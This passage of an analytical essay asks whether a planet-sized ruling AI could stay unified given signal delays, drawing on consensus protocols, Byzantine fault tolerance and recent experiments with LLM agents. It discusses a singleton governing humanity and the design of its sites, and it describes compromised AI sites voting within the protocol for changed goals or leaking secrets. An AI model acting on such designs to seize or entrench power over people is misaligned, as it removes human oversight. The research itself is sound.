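The storm reports were an easy case, because what A adds to the list doesn't depend on what E has added. Fuel releases are harder, because each site has to know about the other's releases before making its own. Suppose each site stamps every request with the time it arrives, and won't handle one stamped noon until it has received every release the other site stamped noon or earlier. If neither site accepts any staleness, then according to the equations they wait for each other forever.

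To avoid this, the lags the sites tolerate around any such loop must add up to more than the delays around it. For A and E, that means more than 240 milliseconds. The sites could instead send every request to a single site that puts the requests in order, but then distant requests would take at least a round trip.

Lee and colleagues call their general calculation pessimistic because it assumes that anything a site learns might affect anything it later sends. Most programs don't work that way, but a mind might, if any new observation could change any of its conclusions. If such an AI were spread over a planet, its sites couldn't all reason from the same up-to-date picture and still respond immediately. Each would have to use an at least slightly outdated picture of the others. This is an inference from the theorem, and a well-designed AI could reduce the limitation by keeping many of its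 lines of thought separate.

### Delays across a planet

Two points on the Earth's surface are at most about 20,000 kilometers apart, half the circumference. Light would cover this distance in 67 milliseconds in a vacuum and about 100 in glass fiber, based on figures in O'Reilly's *Primer on Latency and Bandwidth*. Real connections are slower because cables seldom follow the shortest path and every router adds some delay. A round trip between New York and Sydney would ideally take 160 milliseconds in fiber, but in practice takes 200 to 300.

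Better cables can recover part of the difference. In hollow-core fiber, light travels through an empty channel instead of glass, and Physics World reports that one new design carries signals 45% faster than standard fiber. That would cut the 100 milliseconds to 69. *Real Time Fully Loaded C band Low Latency Long Haul Transmission* (2025), which describes tests over thousands of kilometers, gives a saving of more than 1.5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometers, about the same reduction. Almost no further gain is possible along the surface, and even a straight tunnel through the center of the Earth would only reduce the time to about 42 milliseconds.

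Distance also makes it unclear what the AI believes *now*. If sites in London and Singapore each record something within 10 milliseconds of each other, physics doesn't determine which came first. Lee and colleagues point out that light needs about 32 milliseconds to travel between them, so observers moving at different speeds would disagree about the order. An AI can settle the order by convention, such as by trusting the time stamps, and this works well for most purposes. But there is no single correct snapshot of all its beliefs at one instant, so its sites can only agree on how to construct one.

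#### Sandberg's ratio

Whether 100 milliseconds is long depends on what an AI can do in that time. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about planet-sized computers, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system, L, with the time one step of local processing takes, t. Signals take from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds to cross a human brain, and the fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second, so L/t is between 0.1 and 10. In a microprocessor, it is about 0.3. Both systems are small enough for their speed that a signal can cross them within a few steps.

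To keep the ratio near one, a larger system has to take longer steps. If a step lasts time t and c is the speed of light, the radius can't exceed tc/2, or tc/4 if each part also needs a reply. With steps of a nanosecond, ordinary for a computer chip, the system can only be centimeters across. Sandberg calculates that a system with a radius of 6,000 kilometers, slightly smaller than the Earth, could complete 25 steps a second.

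That figure assumes signals travel straight through the planet at the speed of light. Over optical fiber along the surface, the farthest sites could send each other updates about ten times a second, or five times if each message needs a reply. A single chip performs billions of steps a second, so an AI whose sites all waited for each other's messages before every step would leave nearly all of its speed unused.

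### Faster thought on an effectively larger planet

The most pessimistic account of what this means for a ruling AI is *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a 2011 LessWrong post by Jacob Cannell. Much like Sandberg, he compares communication delay with the speed of thought, and he applies the comparison to history. When messengers took months to carry news, the delay was more than a billion times longer than the millisecond or so that a neuron takes to fire. Languages and cultures drifted apart because new words and customs arose in each place faster than they could spread. Today a message takes 200 to 300 milliseconds to go around the world, only a few hundred times longer than a neuron takes to fire, and cultures seem to be converging again.

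Cannell imagines an electronic mind, built somewhat like a brain, that needs a thousand clock cycles for one second's worth of human thought. At a billion cycles a second, it would think a million times faster than a person and live through a subjective year about every 30 seconds. He thinks a billionfold speed-up might be possible with faster chips and a more efficient design. Signals would travel no faster, so a message sent across the planet would seem far slower to such a mind than to a person.

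| Speed-up | Light appears to travel at | A 100-millisecond delay feels like |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 km per second | a tenth of a second |
| Thousandfold | 300 km per second | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Millionfold | 300 meters per second | 28 hours |
| Billionfold | 30 centimeters per second | about 3 years |

Cannell says that light would seem to travel at 300 centimeters per second to a mind running a billion times faster than a human's. The correct figure is about 30 centimeters per second, which makes his point slightly stronger, and he is right that messages would seem to take years. Light would travel only 30 centimeters in the time the mind takes for one second's worth of thought, which fits his conclusion that its core would have to be about the size of a desktop computer.

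He infers that at a billionfold speed-up, strong singletons would be "unlikely or impossible", as would weaker arrangements such as world governments and modern markets. He adds that Bostrom, in discussing AI as a possible route to a singleton, did not consider how fast such minds might run relative to the speed of light.

Keith Henson reached a similar view in a 2012 article, which Resch's *Upload/Download* (2024) quotes in full. Henson doubts that a mind can "be of one mind" if much of it doesn't know the current situation. He asks how far apart uploaded humans could be if a reply should take no more than two subjective seconds. At a millionfold speed-up, his answer is 300 meters. He pictures them living in a layer around a sphere of that diameter, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling, which would hold about 28 million of them. Running ten times faster would shrink the sphere's diameter by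 a factor of ten and its surface by a factor of a hundred, leaving room for only 280,000. Some of his longer delays are wrong (at light speed, a round trip to the far side of the Earth would feel like a day and a half, not three days), but the trade-off between speed and size is sound.

#### How much of this follows

The physics is hard to dispute, but the claim that long delays would end singletons is much weaker, and Cannell's own historical examples count against it. He compares a millionfold speed-up to the Roman Empire and the United States before the Civil War, when messages were about as slow relative to thought. Both had governments despite the delays. Henson notes that Rome broke up partly because its communications failed, but it had lasted for centuries before that. If the comparison holds, a planetary AI could tolerate a millionfold speed-up, and serious doubt begins somewhere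 between a million and a billion.

The comparison may also exaggerate how much an AI would drift. Languages diverge because people learn them imperfectly from their neighbors and pass the changes on, whereas an AI's sites would work from exact copies of its goals. A commenter on Cannell's post objected that the claim about singletons assumes a lot about how much they rely on communication. A singleton in Bostrom's sense doesn't need anyone in command. Cannell's argument therefore counts much more directly against shared beliefs than against shared goals.

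Another reader complained that Cannell had confused latency with bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. Cannell answered that he had discussed both, and that both make fast minds diverge. He was right, but engineers can increase bandwidth far more than they can reduce latency. In 2011 he put the capacity of all the cables across the Atlantic at about 8 terabits per second. In the hollow-core tests, a single fiber carried 10.3 terabits per second over more than 6,000 kilometers, but this new fiber shortens the delay by less than a third.

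More bandwidth can shorten part of the delay. Cannell imagines sending an entire mind of 10^14 bytes through the transatlantic cables of 2011. By his figures this would take about 100 seconds (he says ten), or roughly 3,000 subjective years for a mind running a billion times faster than a human one. A hundred times the bandwidth would cut this to about 30 years, nearly all of it spent loading the data onto the cable. More cables would reduce the loading time further, but not the three years the signal spends travelling. Two distant sites could therefore know nearly everything about each other as of three subjective years ago. One reader suggested that minds in this position would write longer letters, as people did when the mail was slow.

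The reader who raised bandwidth thought latency mattered most for consciousness. If consciousness is a single sequence of events, as some theories hold, a mind could perhaps stretch over distances too great for a single consciousness. A ruling AI doesn't obviously need to be conscious, let alone have one consciousness, so this limits a particular kind of unity and not the AI's ability to govern.

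#### Fast parts in a slower whole

Sandberg's better answer to Cannell is that a large system need not have a single speed. It can consist of smaller units, each tightly synchronized internally, that exchange messages on a slower timescale and together form a unified whole. The outside world might seem almost frozen to the units but appear to move at a comfortable pace to the whole.

Kleppmann describes a storage system, COPS, that puts a leading server in each data center. Inside a data center, where messages travel quickly, the system is strongly consistent. Between data centers it is only causally consistent, so no request has to wait for a message from another continent. An AI built the same way could have a single up-to-date picture within each site and a slightly old picture of every other site.

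This means the AI could still be unified, but only at the slow level. Each unit could think for a subjective day, or for years, between receiving a message from the far side of the planet and its reply arriving there. How much that matters depends on what the units may do on their own. They resemble government departments if they can only prepare advice for the whole, but are closer to provincial governors if they can make commitments on the AI's behalf. In that case, the whole may learn about a commitment only after the unit has done a great deal of further work that depends on it.

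The AI could also run more slowly. Several of Cannell's readers pointed out that an electronic mind need not think as fast as it can, and that an AI whose goals require communication can wait as long as it takes. Cannell estimates that the brain makes about 3 to 33 decisions a second, depending on their size. The planetary rates calculated from Sandberg's ratio fall in the same range, so an AI as large as the Earth could be about as unified as a human brain if it ran about as slowly. Slower hardware also wastes less energy. Sandberg calculates that one type of processor would give off a thousandth of the heat if it ran at 3% of full speed.

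The objection to slowing down is that it might leave an AI at too great a disadvantage against a rival that thinks a million times faster. A singleton by definition has no rival at its own level, so waiting is less risky for it than for anyone else, although it would have to be sure that nobody was secretly building a rival.

### Decisions that can't wait for a message

So the question is which decisions need agreement across the planet faster than a message can cross it. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) compares two situations on the road. Self-driving cars approaching a four-way intersection must all agree on who has the right of way before any of them enters, and they should wait if the network is slow. When someone presses a brake pedal, the car should brake at once, even if its camera system hasn't yet reported what is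 ahead. Lee and colleagues think a designer should specify, for each function, the right response to latency and what to do if the network is slower than expected.

Most of what a ruling AI decides resembles the intersection, but with far more time. Before releasing 70 units of fuel, site A can ask every other site for its latest figures and get answers in about 200 milliseconds. Loading the fuel takes hours, and building the sea wall takes years. Even a missile gives minutes of warning, and the sites nearest to it can respond without asking the rest of the planet.

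The speed of light also limits how quickly danger can spread from site A to the region around site E. If A sends a warning at once over a good link, it will usually arrive before the danger does, and at worst a few tens of milliseconds after it. The exception is an enemy who has arranged in advance to strike both places at the same moment. Neither site could then consult the other before responding, so both would have to rely on whatever the AI had decided beforehand.

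Electronic markets are the clearest case where much shorter delays already matter to people. Henson quotes an account of trading firms in New York moving into buildings close to the city's main internet connection, because firms farther away were a few microseconds behind. A reader of Cannell's post observed that trading machines can usefully communicate only within a few kilometers, because prices change before a message can travel farther. Yet traders in distant cities still buy and sell the same shares, and prices in one city follow those in another after a short delay. This is some evidence against Cannell's claim that markets would break up, although today's markets are far slower than the ones he has in mind. An AI that ran such a market could avoid the problem by keeping each share's order book at one site.

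Latency limits how many decisions can follow from one another in a given time. If each decision depends on the last and needs answers from the far side of the planet, the AI can make at most about five a second, or 432,000 a day. It can settle any number of unrelated questions in each round, because bandwidth is plentiful. Five successive worldwide decisions a second is far more than enough for governing people, who take days to respond to a new law.

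This delay severely limits an AI's ability to think as one mind. An argument in which distant sites replied to each other a thousand times would take more than three minutes. At a millionfold speed-up, each site would experience that as more than six years, nearly all of it spent waiting for replies. The sites would do better to think separately and compare results now and then, though between comparisons each would reach conclusions that the others had not heard. The AI could still act as one agent if it treated these conclusions as provisional and made important commitments only through the slower process that includes every site. But its sites would never all hold the same beliefs at the same time, even if every link worked.

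## How separated sites can settle on one decision

An AI whose sites hold different beliefs can still act as one agent if they all follow the same decisions. Getting the sites to settle on one decision is called *consensus*. The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* gives the standard definition, in which every site proposes a value and the outcome must meet three conditions: all working sites decide on the same value (*agreement*), a working site proposed that value (*validity*), and every working site decides in a finite time (*termination*). Decisions are also final, so a site can't settle on the old coastal plan at noon and the new one an hour later.

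It is easy to meet two of these conditions and miss the third. Sites that never decide can't disagree or choose something no site proposed. If each site adopts its own proposal, they all decide, but on different things. Sites that always keep the old plan agree immediately, but they violate validity when every site has proposed the new one. None of the conditions requires a good decision, because any working site's proposal satisfies validity.

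### Why no method is certain to finish

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no method can guarantee consensus if messages may take any length of time to arrive and even one site may stop without warning. This holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and even if only one site has to decide eventually. The proof assumes that the sites have no clocks, so they can't tell a site that has stopped from one that is very slow.

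The proof concerns situations in which the sites could still settle on either plan, depending on the order in which messages arrive. Its first step shows that the sites can start in such a situation. If all seven sites propose the same plan, old or new, they must choose it. Suppose the proposals change from old to new one site at a time. If the outcome were certain at every stage, changing one site's proposal, say D's, would at some point turn a certain "old" into a certain "new". But D might stop before sending anything. The other six would then have the same information in both cases and would make the same decision, so the outcome can't have been certain in both.

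The second step shows that the outcome can always stay open longer. Suppose it is open now, and a message is on its way to C. The network must eventually deliver this message, but it may deliver others first. Fischer and his colleagues show that the network can always time the delivery so that the outcome is still open afterwards.

Suppose the message's arrival at C always settled the matter. Which plan won would then depend on when the message arrived. A single event would have to make the difference, with the old plan winning if the message arrived just before it and the new plan winning if the message arrived just after. If that event happens at another site, the order can't matter, because neither site has yet heard from the other about it. If it happens at C, C might stop at that moment. The other sites would then have to decide without knowing whether the event had happened, and their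 decision would have to fit both outcomes, which is impossible.

By repeating the second step for each site in turn, the network can deliver every message and still leave the sites undecided forever. This takes extraordinarily bad luck or a very well-informed enemy, and the theorem doesn't give its probability. The proof allows each site unlimited memory and infinitely many internal states, so it applies to any mind, however intelligent, that always responds in the same way to the same message in the same state.

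The CAP theorem concerns a different difficulty, in which the network loses messages and every site has to respond however isolated it is. In Fischer and colleagues' theorem, every message arrives and there is no deadline, but sites can't tell whether to keep waiting for a silent one. Fischer and colleagues also show that consensus is possible if a majority of sites are working at the start and none stops after that, so the difficulty comes entirely from failures partway through, and better cables wouldn't remove it. But the only risk their theorem poses to an AI is delay, because sites can use a method that never lets them contradict each other and accept that it might not finish.

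### Time-outs and coin tosses

Engineers build such methods on a 1988 paper, *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In it, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer consider networks whose timing is neither perfectly regular nor completely unpredictable. In one version, messages may be late or lost for a while, but from some unknown moment onward they all arrive within a known time. In the other, there is always a limit on delivery time, but nobody knows what it is.

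The methods in "Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" preserve agreement and validity even when the network delays or loses messages, and they guarantee termination once messages arrive reliably and on time. The network has to stay reliable only long enough for the sites to finish. To tolerate *t* sites that stop, the system needs at least 2*t* + 1 sites, so a system of seven can tolerate three stopping.

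Time-outs are safe to use in the methods of Dwork and colleagues, because a wrong guess about a silent site can delay a decision but can't produce two conflicting ones. A design that treated every site that missed a time limit as failed wouldn't have this protection. If the limit were too short, the sites could soon classify each other as failed, and the definition of consensus doesn't require a failed site to agree with anyone.

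Randomness offers another solution. Fischer and his colleagues suggest requiring termination only with probability 1. If sites toss coins when they are stuck, no order of message delivery fixed in advance can keep them stuck for every possible result of the tosses. They might remain undecided for any number of rounds, but the probability that they never decide is zero.

### A majority vote among seven sites

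The best-known practical method is Paxos, which is notoriously hard to understand. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, an equivalent method that is easier to learn. Of 43 students who studied both, 33 answered questions about Raft better than questions about Paxos.

In Raft, one site at a time acts as leader. It writes each proposed decision into a numbered log and sends the entry to the other sites. Once a majority of all the sites have stored an entry, the leader can *commit* it, which makes it final. The leader also sends regular signals to show that it is still there. A site that hears nothing for a while starts a new, higher-numbered *term* and asks the others to elect it. Each site votes at most once per term, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of all the sites, counting those it can't reach.

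Suppose F is leading in term 8 when the network separates A, B, C and D from E, F and G. When the group of four stops hearing from F, each site in it waits for a random time, so that they don't all stand for election at once. B's time runs out first, so it starts term 9 and wins with its own vote and those of A, C and D. It proposes the new coastal plan and commits it once the other three have stored it. F still leads E and G and can write entries in its log, but only three sites can store each entry, so F can't commit anything.

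The two groups cannot communicate, but each can now count its members to find out whether it may make decisions. Four is a majority of seven, so the group of four can approve its region's 70 units of fuel, while the group of three may not approve the other region's 60.

Any two groups of four sites out of seven share at least one member. A set large enough to guarantee this overlap is called a *quorum*, and the overlap protects old decisions when the leader changes. Suppose that just before the break, F had committed an entry that E, G and A had stored but B, C and D had not. A site won't vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own, so A wouldn't vote for B, C or D, and none of them could win without A's vote. Only A could become leader of that group, and its log would already contain the entry.

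When the network recovers, F receives a message from term 9 and steps down, and the new leader's entries replace any that F had not committed. GitHub had trouble with its databases because each coast had accepted changes that the other lacked. Under Raft, F would never have reported its uncommitted entries as final.

The drawback is that the group of three can make no new decisions while the break lasts. It can't get around this by declaring itself a complete AI of three sites, because Raft also requires overlapping majorities for a change of membership. If the network breaks into groups of three, two and two, no group can decide anything. For an AI that is supposed to survive any threat, the destruction of the four sites other than E, F and G would be worse. E, F and G couldn't tell whether those sites were destroyed or only cut off, and the rule would leave these three healthy sites permanently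 unable to decide unless the AI had provided some way to override it.

The method is fast when the links work. A leader needs only the three quickest replies, so a planetary AI could usually commit a decision in less than the 200 milliseconds a round trip to the far side takes. Replacing a lost leader takes longer. Ongaro and Ousterhout suggest waiting 150 to 300 milliseconds before an election, which is too short when an ordinary reply can take 200. If the AI waited a full second and ran a million times faster than a human mind, it would experience more than eleven days without a leader.

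Raft makes the sites agree on decisions, but their beliefs can still differ. Copies of a database that carry out the same commands in the same order end up in the same state because their programs are deterministic. An AI's sites might have different private information and respond differently to an instruction like "protect the coast", so the log would have to record the specific conclusion, such as which wall to build. Even then, the sites don't learn of a decision simultaneously, and they may never have *common knowledge* of it, where every site knows it, every site knows that every site knows it, and so on.

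### Leases

F may not know that it has lost its position. It can't commit anything, but it could go on answering questions from an outdated log or directing machines under decisions that B has since replaced. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) describes this as a routine problem. MongoDB, a database company, runs about 200,000 groups of copies that use a version of Raft, and half of them hold an election in a given week. A leader can avoid stale answers by checking with a majority before each one, but then every answer takes at least a round trip.

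A *lease* avoids this by giving its holder certain rights for a fixed time. The rights expire unless the holder renews them before then. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep copies of files from a central server.

Suppose F has a ten-second lease on the fuel record, counted from the last decision it committed. During those ten seconds, no other leader may commit a change, so F can answer questions immediately. When the network breaks, F can't renew the lease and has to stop answering when it expires, even though no message has reached it. B may win its election within a second, but it waits until F's lease expires before committing anything. B knows when the lease began because at least one site in its group stored F's last committed entry. The AI could lease out command of a region's machines in the same way.

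This requires reasonably good clocks. If F's clock runs slow or B's runs fast, B may start making changes while F still considers its lease valid. Gray and Cheriton point out that the opposite errors only cause extra messages. The clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as the AI knows how far they can drift apart.

Longer leases need fewer renewals but leave a longer gap after a failure. Gray and Cheriton calculated that, on a network with a 100-millisecond round trip, responses would be about 10% slower with ten-second leases than with leases that never expire, and 3.6% slower with thirty-second leases. Davis and colleagues shorten the gap by having the new leader start distributing new entries at once and delay only the final confirmation. The new leader also serves any read that doesn't depend on entries whose status is uncertain, and in one test 99% of reads succeeded immediately.

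### Sites that have turned

A lease works only if its holder stops using it when it expires. If an intruder has changed F's goals, F might keep using the lease, or tell different sites different things. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behavior a *Byzantine fault*, after a story in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) about an army with traitors among its generals.

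In the simplest form of the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. The first lieutenant receives "attack", but the second reports having received "retreat". Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first can't tell which. He must obey a loyal commander, and this one may be loyal, so he has to attack. If the second lieutenant did receive "retreat", the same reasoning makes him retreat, so a treacherous commander can split two loyal lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to larger armies and show that tolerating *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

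Unforgeable signatures would help, because each lieutenant could then prove what the commander had sent. With signed messages, the algorithm by Lamport and his colleagues can handle any number of traitors, but it assumes that a general can detect a missing message. Dwork and her colleagues prove that if messages may be late for an unknown period, tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals, even with signatures.

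*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why the AI needs at least seven sites to tolerate two compromised ones. With seven, it must be able to proceed after hearing from five, because the two compromised sites may never answer. But the two silent sites may instead be uncompromised and behind a slow link, in which case two of the five that answered are compromised. The other three still outnumber them. With only six sites, the AI would have to proceed after hearing from four, and two of those four could be compromised, leaving no uncompromised majority.

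Seven sites can tolerate two compromised ones, but they need quorums of five. Any two groups of five share at least three sites, and at least one of those three is not compromised. A quorum of four isn't enough. Suppose A, B and C have lost contact with E, F and G, while D can still reach everyone but is compromised. D sends A, B and C a vote for the new coastal plan, and sends E, F and G a vote for the old one. Both groups count four votes, so the AI starts to carry out both plans.

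Larger quorums make it harder to carry on during a partition:

| How the seven sites split | Who can decide with quorums of four | Who can decide with quorums of five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | The six | The six |
| 5 and 2 | The five | The five |
| 4 and 3 | The four | Nobody |
| 3, 2 and 2 | Nobody | Nobody |

In the four-three split, both groups now have to stop. Preparing for only one traitor wouldn't let the group of four continue, because two groups of four may share only one site, and that site could be the traitor. The entries for quorums of five assume that every site cooperates. After a five-two split, one traitor among the five can halt the whole AI by not responding.

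Guarding against sites that might turn against the rest reduces availability more than speed. A file system that Castro and Liskov built this way ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one. The loss of availability depends on how many sites might turn. If *f* of the *n* sites might turn, a quorum has to be larger than (*n* + *f*)/2. For two sites out of 101, that means a quorum of 52, one more than a simple majority. If a third of the sites might turn, the AI needs about two thirds of them for every decision, and an enemy could stop it from making decisions by isolating slightly more than a third.

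An AI might try to keep going by expelling sites that don't respond. Castro and Liskov warn against this because, in some earlier systems that did so, an attacker could get honest sites expelled by delaying their messages, which is generally easier than taking over a site. Their own method never relies on timing to keep decisions consistent, so delays can stall decisions but can't make them conflict.

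### Whether changed goals count as a fault

The Byzantine model sets no limits on how a faulty site behaves, so it covers a site pursuing its own goals. Castro and Liskov even suppose that a single adversary coordinates all the faulty sites, but they assume it can't break the cryptography that protects the messages. That assumption is less safe here than in an ordinary network, because a part of a superintelligence that attacks the other parts may be as capable as they are.

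But a site can have the wrong goals and still be working correctly by the protocol's definition. When an intruder changed the goals of one dam site, both sites went on opening the east spillway, so nobody could have noticed the change. A compromised site could likewise propose plans, store entries and cast one vote per term exactly as the protocol requires, while always voting for whatever serves its new goals.

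Lamport and his colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a vote between two options only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and in that case neither option can be called bad. But a traitor that also writes the proposals could offer a plan with a flaw that the loyal sites overlook. A traitor could also pass the AI's secrets to an enemy, which Castro and Liskov's method doesn't prevent. Consensus keeps the AI's sites in agreement, but it guards against bad decisions only as far as the loyal sites can recognize them.

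A more serious difficulty is the assumption that only a few sites will turn malicious. Castro and Liskov assume that failures are independent, and to make this realistic they recommend giving every machine its own version of the program and a different operating system, password and administrator. An AI made of exact copies runs the same program at every site. If some unusual input or a slow drift in reasoning can change the goals of one copy, it can probably change the goals of all seven, which would then reach consensus on carrying out the wrong aims. Spanner's two worst outages were milder examples of this problem, since they came from bugs in every copy at once.

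Building the sites differently would reduce the risk, but separate teams of programmers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places, according to *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about Castro and Liskov's paper of the same name. Identical copies were also the easiest way to give every site of an AI the same goals, and sites built independently might differ in their goals from the start. The Byzantine bounds are therefore most useful against threats that affect one site at a time, such as a local intruder or damaged hardware. They don't protect against a change of goals that a quorum properly adopts, because the protocol would count the sites that refused it as faulty.

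### Experiments with language models

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether groups of AI agents can reach agreement by talking. They gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification and then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop or after 50 rounds.

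In 600 trials without any traitors, groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a small model, either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, reached valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its trials and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. In most failures, the agents ran out of time before agreeing. They seldom stopped on a wrong or divided answer.

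Warning the agents that traitors might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. When Berdoz and colleagues added traitors to a group of eight honest agents, a single traitor made agreement collapse, again mostly through stalemate. These traitors were weaker than those in the Byzantine model because they had to send the same message to everyone.

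The agents in this experiment had to improvise a way of agreeing. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested what happens when agents get help from a classical method, using a similar game with fifteen honest copies of an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. In theory, fifteen honest agents can withstand up to seven traitors, but these often failed with two. In one set of trials, with ten per condition, the agents agreed seven times with no traitors, once with two and three times with four. Allowing more rounds didn't reliably help.

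Anand and Pappas then added a filter. Before an honest agent saw the proposals, the program discarded as many of the highest and lowest numbers as there were traitors. Agreement rose to about 100%, and stayed there when the program assumed six traitors but there were four, two or none. The filter even worked with more traitors than the theory allows, but only because these traitors proposed numbers near the extremes, which it removed. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer traitor could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals.

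*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also tries to bring classical methods to language models, but it deals with answers instead of numbers. Each agent judges for itself how much confidence another agent's answer deserves, because a traitor would lie about its own confidence.

The stalemates are poor evidence about a superintelligence, because the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of 2026. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to reach agreement by conversation. It could run Raft or Castro and Liskov's method as an ordinary program and use its intelligence only to decide what to propose. The filter shows how much ordinary code can achieve, since one line succeeded where the models' own judgment had failed. The stalemates do show that agents with a shared aim and working links don't automatically agree, so a superintelligence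 would still need a protocol.

A proven protocol is also hard to implement correctly. Davis and his colleagues report errors in how two widely used versions of Raft handle leases, one known since 2016 and the other since 2024, and neither had been fixed when they wrote. A superintelligence could presumably prove that its program had no such errors, but the proof would still depend on assumptions about the world, such as that no more than two sites have turned against the rest.

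*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points to a problem that better code wouldn't remove. Classical protocols treat a majority as settled, but agents that reason may change their minds after hearing each other's arguments. In the paper's example, three models answer a question about a number sequence with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, the answers are 13, 17 and 13. The new majority is correct, so a system that stopped after the first round would have committed to the wrong answer.

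The Aegean protocol accepts an answer only after enough agents have held it for several rounds in a row. It doesn't wait for slow agents once a quorum has replied. This can save a lot of time, because on difficult mathematics problems the slowest of three models took 371 seconds per round and the fastest took 6. Aegean finished between 1.2 and 20 times faster than existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

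Ruan and colleagues also prove that Aegean's answers never get worse from one round to the next, but the proof assumes that an agent that sees several solutions always does at least as well as the best of them. Their data don't fully support that assumption. On those mathematics problems, a weak model's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4% after it saw a stronger model's reasoning, but the stronger model had scored 70% on its own.

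A superintelligence's sites would keep reasoning after a vote. Suppose A thinks of a decisive objection to the coastal plan an hour after B has committed it. B's entry stays in the log, but A can propose a replacement. Until a quorum accepts that proposal, A has to help build a wall that it believes is a mistake. If it refuses, the sites no longer act on one decision, even though they still share the same goals.

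## Acting during a partition and reconciling afterwards

Under majority voting, E, F and G can't make any new decisions until they regain contact with the other four sites. An availability-first AI would let them keep making decisions. Each group would act on what it knew, record what it did, and resolve the differences once messages got through again.

Engineers were building systems like this well before the CAP theorem. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Almeida, 2023) describes an early one, Bayou, in which every site accepted writes immediately but treated them as tentative. The sites later agreed on one order for all the writes, and any site that had applied them in a different order undid them and reapplied them in the agreed order. Amazon's Dynamo, which stored shopping carts, made the approach popular with web companies. Its designers worried that even a brief outage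 would lose the company money and customers' trust.

### What sites can promise without waiting

The basic guarantee of such systems is eventual consistency. According to Almeida, the researchers who introduced the term meant that every update eventually reaches every site, and that any two sites with the same updates hold the same data. Updates would never stop on a planet, so this original meaning is more useful to an AI than one that only requires agreement once updates stop. A and E would agree whenever they had received the same updates, even if more were on the way.

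Causal consistency never shows a site an effect before its cause, whereas eventual consistency doesn't restrict what a site sees before the sites converge. Mahajan, Alvisi and Dahlin define causal consistency in *Consistency, Availability, and Convergence* through a relation of "happening before". One operation happens before another if the same site did it earlier, if the later one read what the earlier one wrote, or if a chain of such steps connects them. A read must take account of every write that happened before it. Suppose A adopts the new coastal plan while E confirms the old one, and neither has heard from the other. Neither write happened before the other, so they are *concurrent*, and a site that later receives both must report both.

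Mahajan and his colleagues prove that an always-available system can guarantee little more than causal consistency. The strongest guarantee it can provide is *real-time causal consistency*, which adds only that an operation can't be ordered before one that finished before it began. The theorem assumes that every read and write succeeds, no matter which messages the network loses. It also assumes that the system is *one-way convergent*, which means roughly that when one site's messages reach another, the receiver eventually incorporates the updates the sender had. Without this condition, a system could meet very strict consistency standards if every site ignored all the others.

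The proof forces a supposedly stronger system to produce a history that its designer claims is impossible. Suppose the designer claims that A and E can never adopt different plans. As in the proof of the CAP theorem, the network can lose every message between them while clients ask them for different plans, and an available system must accept both writes. Mahajan and colleagues show how to force any history that real-time causal consistency allows, by delivering exactly the messages that the history needs.

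They also show how to keep the guarantee. Each site labels its writes with a row of numbers, which count the writes it knows about from each site. A's adoption of the new plan might carry the label (1,0,0,0,0,0,0), and E's confirmation of the old one (0,0,0,0,1,0,0). Each label is higher than the other in one position, so the writes are concurrent. If E had known of A's decision, its label would have been (1,0,0,0,1,0,0), and every site could tell that E had overruled A deliberately. No site has to wait for a message before it reads or writes, so this works at any distance. By contrast, Almeida thinks strong consistency would be completely unsuitable for a system that covered both Earth and a colony on Mars.

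*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) derives the result again in a more general framework and adds that it covers only guarantees that don't depend on reading the real time. An AI with accurate clocks might therefore be able to guarantee slightly more, though E still couldn't learn from a clock what A has done. Jepsen, which tests databases for consistency errors, points out that causal consistency fails if clients may switch freely between sites. A patrol ship might report a mine to E, sail into A's region, and find that A's chart doesn't show it. To prevent this, the ship would have to stay with one site or carry its own records.

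A compromised site can also send conflicting information to different groups. Mahajan and his colleagues found that in several proposed systems, such a site could leave honest sites permanently unable to see each other's writes. They offer a weaker guarantee that treats the compromised site as several separate sites, each with its own history, and limits how many of these the honest sites accept. Unlike consensus, which needs more than two thirds of the sites to be honest, this guarantee works with any number of compromised sites, because the sites never have to settle on one decision.

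### Records that merge

Sites that have acted separately need a way to combine their records without losing anything. A *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT, is a counter, set or other kind of record with a built-in rule for this. In one common design, sites send each other their whole record from time to time, and the receiver merges it with its own. Writing ⊔ for the merge, the rule has to satisfy three equations:

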